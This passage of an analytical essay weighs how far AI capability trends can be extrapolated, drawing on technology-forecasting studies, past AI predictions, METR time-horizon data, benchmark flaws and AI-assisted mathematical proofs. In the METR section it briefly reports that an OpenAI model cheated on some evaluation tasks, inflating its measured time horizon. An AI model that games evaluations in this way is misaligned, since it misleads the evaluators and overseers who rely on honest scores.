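The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, since the number of breakthroughs should depend on how much research people do. Bloom and colleagues model the rate of economic growth as research effort multiplied by research productivity, and the rate of breakthroughs can be modeled the same way. Doubling effort at the same productivity would lower the chance of no breakthroughs in three years from 37% to 14%. If each breakthrough also took twice as much work to find, the chance would return to 37%. If each took twice as much work but effort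 stayed the same, the chance would rise to 61%.

Spending on AI research and the number of researchers grew enormously between 2012 and 2024, yet the gaps between the four breakthroughs were about five, three and four years. Breakthroughs could have become harder to find about as fast as effort grew. The spacing could also reflect how people make such lists, since they tend to remember a few landmarks per decade regardless of how much else happened.

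AI itself may add to research effort. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents seem to contribute much less to the ideas. According to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's specialists said that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, though one pretraining researcher credited an agent with suggesting important ideas. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. For now, AI probably does more to speed up the testing of ideas than to supply new ones.

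Large gains could continue through three years without a breakthrough, because old inventions such as the transformer can keep producing them as compute grows. METR looked for obstacles to progress when it reviewed Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would greatly slow progress in the following 12 months, but that it had no confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the review.

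## How well trends have predicted technology, including AI

METR's reviewers couldn't confidently say what would slow AI progress over the next year. Forecasters of other technologies have often faced the same uncertainty and extended the trend anyway. Their results give some idea of how far a technology usually departs from its past rate of improvement.

### Forecasting 53 technologies from past data

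Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For every past year the data allowed, they forecast later costs using only the five yearly changes up to that point. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead to compare with actual costs.

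They treated the logarithm of each technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is the average yearly change, and $n_t$ is a random shock whose typical size is $s$. The shocks accumulate, so the effect of a bad year on cost is permanent. The forecast therefore starts from the latest cost and extends the average past change. If we instead fitted a straight line through the whole history, we would be assuming that costs return to that line.

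Such a forecast goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks arrive each year, and over $t$ years they add $s^2 t$ to the variance of the error. The forecaster also has only $m$ past changes from which to estimate $\mu$, so the estimate has a variance of $s^2/m$. The forecast multiplies that mistake by $t$, which multiplies its variance by $t^2$. Together:

$$\text{variance of the error} = s^2\left(t + \frac{t^2}{m}\right)$$

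With ten years of data, the typical forecast error is about $1.5s$ at two years ahead and $4.5s$ at ten. For solar panels, $s$ is about 0.15 and costs have fallen by about 10% a year. The typical error is about 26% at two years and nearly a factor of two at ten. The ten-year forecast is that panels will cost 37% of what they do now, with a typical range from 19% to 72%.

The real errors were larger, with squares averaging about twice what this formula gives, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this with one extra number, which raises the two errors to about $1.9s$ and $5.9s$. They chose that number to match the observed errors, so the good fit is less impressive than it looks, although the same number worked for horizons from one to twenty years.

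The researchers found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, so technologies fell behind their trends about as often as they got ahead. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast. Forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to the 16 years they tested, which suggests that a forecaster should be slow to replace a long trend with a recent, faster one. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable, with $s$ rising roughly in proportion to the rate of improvement.

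The last result implies wide margins of error for AI forecasts. The 50% time horizon has doubled about every six months, a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year, compared with 0.84 for DNA sequencing, the fastest improver in the study. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves relating $s$ to the rate, and extending them to AI's rate gives an $s$ of about 0.64 or 1.07. A two-year forecast from a seven-year record would then predict 16-fold growth, with a typical range of 6-fold to 45-fold using the first value and 3-fold to 90-fold using the second. These ranges are only a rough guide, because the calculation extends the curves beyond their data and applies them to something that isn't a cost. But even 3-fold growth would take a 16-hour horizon past a full working week, so the wide margins weaken a forecast of a particular level much more than a forecast of a large gain.

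### Does progress follow time or effort?

A trend line treats progress as a matter of time passing. The alternative is that it follows from effort, in which case the trend should bend when the effort does. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tried to separate these ideas by testing six formulas on 62 technologies in the same way, forecasting each cost from earlier data only. The two that matter most here are

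$$\text{Moore's law: } c = B e^{-rt} \qquad\qquad \text{Wright's law: } c = B x^{-w}$$

where $c$ is the cost of one unit, $t$ is time and $x$ is the total number of units ever made. $B$, $r$ and $w$ are constants that differ between technologies. Wright proposed his law in 1936 for aircraft, and people usually explain it as learning by doing.

Wright's law gave only slightly better forecasts than Moore's law, because production grew roughly exponentially for nearly every technology in the data. If total production $x$ grows as $e^{gt}$, then $x^{-w}$ equals $e^{-wgt}$, and Wright's law becomes Moore's law with $r = wg$. When Nagy and colleagues wrote, solar production was doubling about every three years and panel costs were falling by about 10% a year. That makes $w$ about 0.43, so each doubling of production cut costs by about a quarter. If production had doubled only every six years,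 Wright's law would have predicted a fall of about 5% a year, while Moore's law would still have predicted 10%.

This is close to the disagreement between people who extend the AI trend and people who forecast from compute and spending. Their predictions are similar while inputs grow fast but differ if that growth slows. Nagy and colleagues had almost no examples of technologies whose production stopped growing exponentially, so their data can't show which law would hold in that case. Moore's law succeeded in periods when effort was also growing, so its record is little evidence of how long AI would keep improving if its inputs grew more slowly.

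The near-tie also means that one method's success adds little support to the other. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that the two laws' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size, so both generally mispredict the same technologies.

Simple trends have done well against expert opinion. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three, according to a survey that Farmer and Lafond cite. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2021 comparison by Meng and colleagues, in which curves like Wright's predicted the costs of energy technologies better than experts did. So a forecaster who knows only a technology's cost history is not at much of a disadvantage, and may do better than people with a stake in the result.

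### Why AI might be less predictable than these data suggest

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose costs hadn't clearly fallen, including nuclear power, crude oil and gas pipelines. They judged this on each technology's full history, including the years they later used to test forecasts. A technology that improved for ten years and then got worse for ten would probably have been dropped, and its bad forecasts would not have counted. The measured errors therefore come mostly from trends that lasted.

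The sample is also lopsided. About three-quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals and metals, and many of the chemical series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Those series end just before the 1973 crisis sharply raised the price of oil, which plastics are made from. Nagy and colleagues also chose technologies for which data existed, and a technology that failed is less likely to have ten unbroken years of price and production data.

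The larger problem is that both studies are about cost. The cost of a watt of solar capacity can fall for decades while the panel does the same job. The closest equivalent in AI is the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, which has fallen very fast. The studies are fairly good evidence that this cost will keep falling and that abilities that are expensive today will become cheap. They are weaker evidence about how far the best models will advance, because a technology can keep getting cheaper long after its best performance stops improving. Flying, for example, became much cheaper in the decades after 1976, but no jet has beaten the speed record set that year.

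### Two trends that lasted and two that stopped

Some of the forecasts below were too low and others were too high. In the first two cases, forecasters expected a trend to level off, but it continued. The extrapolations in the last two rows assume that an earlier growth rate stayed constant.

| Trend | Forecast or extrapolation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New solar power installed each year | Decline to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, in the International Energy Agency's 2018 outlook | 634 GW in 2025 |
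| Birth rates in countries where they were falling | An early levelling-off, in successive UN projections | Years of further decline in many countries |
| Airspeed record | About 6,500 km/h by 1976, from the growth between 1945 and 1965 | About 3,530 km/h in 1976, and no increase since |
| Processor clock speed | Over 1,000 gigahertz (GHz) by 2026, from the growth between 1978 and 2004 | A little over 6 GHz |

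Famous cases like these can't show how often trends stop, but they are useful for asking what someone could have known at the time.

In 2018, nothing obvious stood in the way of further growth in solar power. Costs were falling, sunlight was plentiful, and solar supplied only a small share of the world's electricity. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) criticised the International Energy Agency (IEA) for consistently underestimating solar, and pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) reprinted a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that showed the same mistake year after year. The agency's scenarios are not pure forecasts, because they partly reflect government policies already in place or announced. But pv magazine also reported on a review of every outlook from 1993 to 2022, which found that the projections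 of total energy demand had mostly been accurate, while those for solar had been far too low. Forecasters may find rapid growth hard to believe even when they predict slower changes well.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes solar deployment as growing at the same rate every year, which is out of date. RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* reports that yearly installations grew 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the International Energy Agency expects installations to fall 14% to 547 GW in 2026, the first fall in over a decade.

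The main reason is a change to China's electricity market in 2025, which forced solar and wind producers to sell their power at much lower prices. Forecasters knew about the change and still underestimated its effect. Early in 2025 the research firm BloombergNEF projected 753 GW for 2026, which pv magazine reports it later cut to 649 GW. By November 2026 it expected 556 GW. The first projection was more than a third higher than the last, even though forecasters had already learned not to underestimate solar.

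Farmer and Lafond's extrapolation of solar energy is another example of a trend extended too far. Besides forecasting costs, they noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades, and that at this pace it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They offered this as a simple extrapolation with no margin of error, and warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. Their trend implied that solar would supply about 11% of the world's energy in 2025. RenewEconomy puts solar's share that year at about 9% of electricity, or roughly 4% of all energy if electricity accounts for about 40% of energy use, as it did when Farmer and Lafond wrote. Their trend was therefore about three times too high. The official scenario they compared it with had solar at 16% of electricity in 2050, which now looks much too low.

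Birth rates had no obvious stopping point above zero either. Nothing in biology or economics fixes a floor at 1.5 children per woman or at 1.0. The UN's method assumes that very low birth rates eventually stabilise or recover, as they did in some European countries. That was a reasonable guess about the long run, but it didn't specify when this would happen. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* acknowledges that South Korea's rate may finally have stopped falling.

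The airspeed record is different because engineers could foresee obstacles to higher speeds. At three times the speed of sound, the air heats an aircraft's skin beyond what aluminium can withstand, so the builders of the SR-71, the American spy plane that set the 1976 record, had to use titanium. Extending the 1945–65 trend also leads to the absurd prediction that aircraft would reach orbital speed (about 28,000 km/h) by about 2000. Yet physics alone didn't stop the record at 3,530 km/h, since the X-15, an experimental rocket plane that a bomber carried into the air, had flown twice as fast in 1967. There was also little demand for faster aircraft, because by then satellites could take the photographs, missiles could carry the weapons, and few passengers would pay for more speed. Considering that demand could have produced a better forecast than extending the trend alone.

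Clock speed is the clearest case of a limit that people could calculate in advance. The power a transistor uses is roughly

$$P \propto C V^2 f$$

where $C$ is its capacitance (how much charge it stores for each volt), $V$ is the voltage and $f$ is the clock speed. For decades, when engineers made transistors smaller by some factor $k$, they could divide $C$ and $V$ by $k$ and multiply $f$ by $k$. Power per transistor then fell by $k^2$, which exactly made up for fitting $k^2$ times as many into the same area, so the chip got no hotter. But transistors leak more current as the voltage falls, and eventually engineers couldn't lower it further. With $V$ fixed, power per transistor stays the same while $k^2$ times as many share the same area. Each generation, with $k$ about 1.4, would then produce twice as much heat per square centimetre.

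Pat Gelsinger, an Intel executive, warned in 2001 that chips would give off heat as intensely as a nuclear reactor within a few years if nothing changed. Intel kept raising clock speeds until 2004, when it cancelled a planned 4 GHz chip. The industry didn't act until about three years after the warning, even though the limit was well understood and the calculation was right.

Computers kept getting more powerful after clock speeds stopped rising, because chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Moore's law as many S-curves laid on top of one another, one for each innovation. A forecaster in 2004 could have correctly predicted the end of rising clock speeds and still been wrong to conclude that computers would stop getting more powerful.

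### Early forecasts about AI

AI's reputation for broken promises comes mostly from forecasts that weren't based on trends. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network, and *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the machine to be able to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence. Around the same time, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That took almost forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which was wrong by at least decades.

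More recent predictions about driverless cars were also too optimistic. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none.

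All these people had seen a machine do something impressive and guessed how long the rest would take, without a series of measurements to extend. Their failures are good evidence against forecasting from a demonstration, and driverless cars also show that the last step, from working most of the time to working almost always, can take longer than all the earlier ones. But the failures are much weaker evidence against forecasting from a measured trend. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* similarly judges *MIT Technology Review*'s lists of coming breakthroughs to be poor forecasts, and suggests that watching for technologies that are already improving rapidly might work better than looking for new science.

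### Forecasts with numbers attached

People have made numerical forecasts about modern AI only since about 2020, so few of them have come due. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had a forecasting company pay people to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. The first year's results were these:

| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
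|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters were much too cautious about MATH, on which the best score in 2021 had been about 7%. They expected models to reach 52% in 2025, but a Google model nearly reached that score in 2022. They had no trend to extend, because the benchmark was only a few months old. They did fairly well on the video test. They were too optimistic about the images deliberately altered to fool models, so their errors can't all come from a general habit of underestimating AI. Progress was fastest on the tests that language models could take.

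The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, whose participants included AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events). They gave probabilities for results on MATH, MMLU and a reading test, and for an AI system performing at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average across these four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes about a 10% chance, and experts gave them about 25%. Superforecasters gave the Olympiad result, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, a 2.3% chance, and experts gave it 8.6%.

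The four surprises in the same direction are less damning than they look, because the same improvements in language models drove all of them. Anyone who underestimated those improvements was bound to be wrong each time, so the four are closer to one surprise than to four. The experts' better result is some evidence that knowledge of the field helped. But they would also have done better if experts are always more optimistic about their own field and their optimism happened to be right this time.

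The best-known forecast to overestimate the pace of progress is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by a group that included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander. It predicted that AI agents would score 85% on a benchmark of real software fixes by mid-2025, but the best published score that summer was about 75%. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the measures it could count was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. A later grading put this figure at about 75%.

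In the scenario, AI can do all the work of the best programmers by March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would happen around March 2028, and at 75%, around November 2027. The group graded its own work, and the pace varied a good deal from one measure to another. Still, an error of this size is small for a forecast that most readers considered extreme. But the grading covers only the easier part of the forecast, because the scenario's later events depend on AI greatly speeding up its own development.

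Predictions about AI as good as people at everything are almost useless for judging accuracy, because nobody can score them yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same machines, yet the answers are 69 years apart. Rewording a question while keeping the same definition can shift the estimate by another 10 to 15 years. The researchers' earlier answers can hardly have been well founded if one year of news changed them so much. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to tell which methods are reliable. Language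 models drafted their text, and staff at the research organisation RAND checked it.

The record is short, but since 2021 most forecasters have underestimated AI's performance on specific tests, while the most dramatic scenario predicted too much progress. Simply extending the trend seems to have worked at least as well as either. METR's original trend, extended from GPT-5, would have predicted a time horizon of about six and a half hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a little over half of METR's estimate. That error is about as large as METR's usual margin of error for a single measurement.

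### Checks on an extrapolation

A forecaster should compare how far ahead a trend line runs with how long the trend has lasted. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, future shocks contribute $t$ to the error, and uncertainty about the true rate contributes $t^2/m$. The two are equal when $t = m$, so once a forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back, most of its error comes from uncertainty about that rate. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of $s$ for three possible starting dates.

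| Record | 2 years ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (from 2024) | 2.0 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| 7 years (from 2019) | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 14 years (from 2012) | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.1 |

The starting date of the data hardly affects a forecast for the next two years. For a forecast ten years ahead, the faster growth since 2024 is a much worse guide than the record since 2019, if the rate is stable enough for the formula to apply. But if the faster growth comes from a lasting change, such as the arrival of reasoning models, the older data will be misleading. Forecasters can't use the formula to determine whether the rate is stable or has changed lastingly.

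A curve's fit to past data is a poor guide to how well it will predict. Nagy and colleagues dropped one of their six formulas, a combination of Moore's and Wright's laws, because it made large, erratic errors on later years despite matching the data it was fitted to. A formula with more adjustable parameters can fit noise in the data. The sigmoids that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data have this weakness, and so does any scenario with many parameters adjusted to match recent results. A fair test compares forecasts made from the same starting data before the results came in. For AI capability, only a handful of forecasts meet that standard, and they cover about five years.

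The measure must also mean the same thing over time. Farmer and Lafond give television sets as a bad example because a 1980 set is a different product from a 1950 set, whereas a kilowatt-hour of electricity stays the same. AI measures are closer to the television example. Changing the task suite alone raised METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by as much as the trend normally adds in about four months. A forecaster who combined old-suite values for early models with new-suite values for later ones would have counted that revision as progress.

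Finally, a forecaster should look for limits and try to estimate when the trend will reach them. Engineers could do this for chip heat in 2001, but nobody could for solar power in 2018. AI's closest equivalent to chip heat is probably the cost of training frontier models, which has grown 3.5-fold a year. Five more years at that rate would make training more than 500 times as expensive.

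## Whether the measures track real improvement

A forecast that the time horizon will double again is useful only if a doubling corresponds to a definite gain in capability and that gain also appears outside the test. There are reasons to doubt both conditions.

### What a doubling is worth

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the formula's straight line with a flexible curve $f$, which could be steep in some places and flat in others:

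$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

As before, $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a human takes on the task, in minutes, and $\alpha$ is higher for more capable models. The curve $f$ converts that time into difficulty for AI.

The fitted curve of difficulty against the logarithm of task length is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. In METR's data, a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which difficulty matches its ability, so where the curve is flat, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

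To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four of them and predicted the results on the fifth. Their predictions beat those of a METR-style fit on all 12 accuracy measures they used. Most of the gain in accuracy came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest models, the old and new fits are nearly the same, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest values.

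Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential pattern, and one of their results supports METR. When they plotted ability ($\alpha$) instead of hours and rescaled it, the points fell almost exactly on METR's published horizons ($R^2 = 0.996$). METR's chart seems to track something real, but "ability" describes it better than "hours". Under this formula, a given gain in $\alpha$ multiplies a model's odds of success on every task by the same factor, so steady growth in $\alpha$ has a clear meaning whatever the shape of $f$.

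Converting future ability into hours is riskier. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and nobody knows how $f$ behaves beyond that. If $f$ has another flat stretch, horizons could grow from days to weeks with little gain in ability. If $f$ gets steeper, horizons could almost stop growing while models kept improving. The forecast by Ho and colleagues of a 17-week horizon in 2028 depends entirely on this unmeasured part of the curve.

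### Where the tests run out

Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so a single task can change a model's success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. Only new tasks, not more runs of the existing ones, can add much information, because a model's attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, whereas the METR-style fit would imply about 60% if attempts were independent.

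METR (2026) got three very different time horizons from one set of runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that had cheated on some tasks.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of at least 24. At the average pace since GPT-2, a 24-fold increase would take more than two years. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust, so it relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge what the model could do. That is reasonable for an evaluator that has to judge a new model. But if METR places a model on the trend partly because of the trend, the model can't count as evidence that the trend has continued.

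When a test has too few hard tasks, it can't show whether progress is slowing down or speeding up, so scores near the maximum are weak evidence for either. In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, which extend the range of ability the test can measure, although open-ended work is harder to score.

### Gaps and faults in the record

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones, but the public data were too thin, so it became an audit of those data. It covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the 35 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026.

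Any estimate of how much a tenfold increase in compute adds to the time horizon is therefore based on seven data points. This is a problem for the causal view, which depends on the link between compute and horizon. Ho and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using capability scores instead of horizons and by studying families of models with known compute. But their slope may not hold for the newest closed models, whose compute only the companies know.

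Costa also compared seven models that METR had measured with both versions of its task suite, and fitted a line to the logarithms of their horizons:

$$\log_2 H_{\text{new}} = a + 1.206\,\log_2 H_{\text{old}}$$

If the slope were 1, the new suite would multiply every model's horizon by the same factor, and the doubling time would not change. The slope is 1.206, so each doubling on the old suite corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. A doubling time of seven months on the old suite would become 5.8 months on the new one, even though the models are the same. The size of this effect is uncertain because the estimate uses only seven models. The 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.02 to 1.39, which corresponds to doubling times from 6.9 down to 5.0 months.

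Of the audit's 71 quantitative findings, 52 came from METR's time-horizon work. Costa rightly points out that these aren't 52 independent confirmations, because results that share tasks and methods may also share errors. But the count probably exaggerates the problem. The 52 findings are METR's 50% and 80% horizons for 26 of the models, and counting each model once would lower METR's share from 73% to 58%. Costa also selected the systems for an analysis of compute and capability, and doesn't claim that they represent the whole field.

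The ECI best addresses the worry about relying on METR, because it draws on dozens of benchmarks from many groups. Its weakness is that some of those benchmarks are faulty. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs that models try to fix, was long among the most closely watched coding tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems, chosen because models often failed them. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions, and frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

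These two faults push scores in opposite directions. The faulty tests affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. If they rejected every correct fix, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and scores would level off there even if models kept improving. A model that had memorised the accepted answers could score higher without being a better programmer. The *AI 2027* scenario wrongly predicted a score of 85% for mid-2025, which models might not have been able to reach without memorised answers. Epoch now rates the benchmark as flawed, and Zvi notes that Epoch's reviews found severe issues in some other common benchmarks.

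Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the effect of a fault in any one of them, but it doesn't remove a fault they share, such as training data that increasingly resemble the tests.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR scored its tasks for "messiness" on a scale from 0 to 16. Second Thoughts reports that the average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For example, METR's tasks never require a model to ask a colleague what a client meant. METR found fairly similar results on its tidier and messier tasks, which is mildly reassuring, but the comparison covers only the lower half of the scale.

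Outside software, the time a task takes a human may be a poor measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by METR's own staff in which human time was a poor guide to which video-understanding tasks AI could do, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues with a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where a model is as likely to fail at a ten-minute task as at a five-hour one, its time horizon means very little, even if it grows steadily.

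The gap between scores and useful output appears even in programming, where AI is strongest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

One reading is that the gains in capability are largely an illusion. A bottleneck would produce the same numbers, though. Suppose that coding makes up a share $c$ of the work behind a release, that it becomes 2.8 times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. The work per release then falls to

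$$(1-c) + \frac{c}{2.8}$$

of its old level. Releases rise by 30% when this equals $1/1.3$, which happens when $c$ is about 0.36. The figures would therefore fit a world in which AI really makes coding almost three times as fast, and coding is a little over a third of the job. In that world, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%.

This calculation is generous to AI, because it uses the largest figure for coding activity and assumes that more activity means faster work. A bottleneck in development alone also doesn't easily explain the downloads. Perhaps many of the extra releases weren't worth much to anyone, or perhaps people want only so much software.

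Profits show a similar pattern. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, which suggests that better models weren't quickly helping more firms profit from AI. AI's total effect on profit could still have grown, because a yes-or-no question doesn't measure larger gains at firms that had already answered yes.

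The two results show that a forecast of capability can be right even when a forecast of output based on it is badly wrong. Neither result shows that models have stopped improving.

### Problems that nobody wrote as a test

AI's mathematical results from autumn 2026 are evidence of capability that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Mathematicians had worked on the problems for years or generations, so models had no answer key to memorise, and no test designer could have made the questions too easy.

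Many of the new proofs are written in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. A proof that passes could still be worthless if the file stated a different theorem from the famous problem, or if the checker had a bug. Both possibilities matter for the Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines that he had developed with Claude.

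The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the result a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that number theorists had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

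Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate set of checks at MIT. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and all 175,187 of its files passed. Sutherland ran the checks with Anthropic's coding tool but also published the files. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the fastest check in under four minutes. The proof also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. Reports of a proof of the "generalized" Riemann Hypothesis refer only to that family.

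On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities published confirmation that the theorem was the real problem. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, published on 25 November, still says that nobody beyond the team had reported confirming this. The remaining doubts concern understanding and credit. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understood the proof, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute hadn't decided whether to award its $1 million prize.

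Claude's share of the work is less certain than the theorem, because the public evidence for it is Alpöge's own account. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One technique in that proof doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of transformations. He says Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be and "far outpaced" him towards the end. If his account is accurate, Alpöge chose the direction and Claude supplied essential steps that he couldn't.

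The evidence for other results from the same months varies a good deal.

| Result | Who produced it | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann Hypothesis | Alpöge with Claude | Certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities; several independent proof checkers |
| Unique Games Conjecture | An OpenAI model | Lean proof; close study by specialists |
| Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture | The startup Physical Superintelligence, with an internal Claude model | Lean proof; experts have understood it and written an explanation |
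| Exponential Time Hypothesis (refuted) | An OpenAI model | Announcement only, as of mid-November |
| Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with AI | None outside the team, as of late November |

The middle three rows rely on *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026), from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. The Unique Games Conjecture states that even when some solution satisfies 99% of the equations in a system, finding one that satisfies just 1% is intractable. Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, studied OpenAI's proof with Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture. She said the proof's main innovation was a new way of encoding information that gets around the obstacles that had stopped earlier attempts. This is good evidence that a model can find a new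 idea, at least in a field where it can test ideas against a strict checker.

The Navier–Stokes claim deserves much more caution. The claim is that, under the standard equations, a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed with no outside force acting on it. In late November, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked the proof and that a numerical certificate it depends on was still unreleased. In September, Alpöge and Buckmaster, and separately OpenAI, announced results on an easier version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

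The verified proofs make it very hard to argue that rising mathematics scores came mostly from leaked questions or narrow practice. They may also show how fast ability was growing. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, although it raised the share of the zeros proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The full proof came a little over three months later. But the August attempt didn't have the same human guidance, and the model may have been different, so the comparison can't separate Claude's improvement from Alpöge's contribution.

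These proofs can't show a trend, because the companies publish successes and nobody outside knows how many other problems their models failed to solve. Aaronson was surprised that OpenAI's October release didn't include his conjecture, and assumed the company had tried it. The time horizon can't measure the proofs either, because no one has measured how long it takes a person to prove the Riemann Hypothesis.

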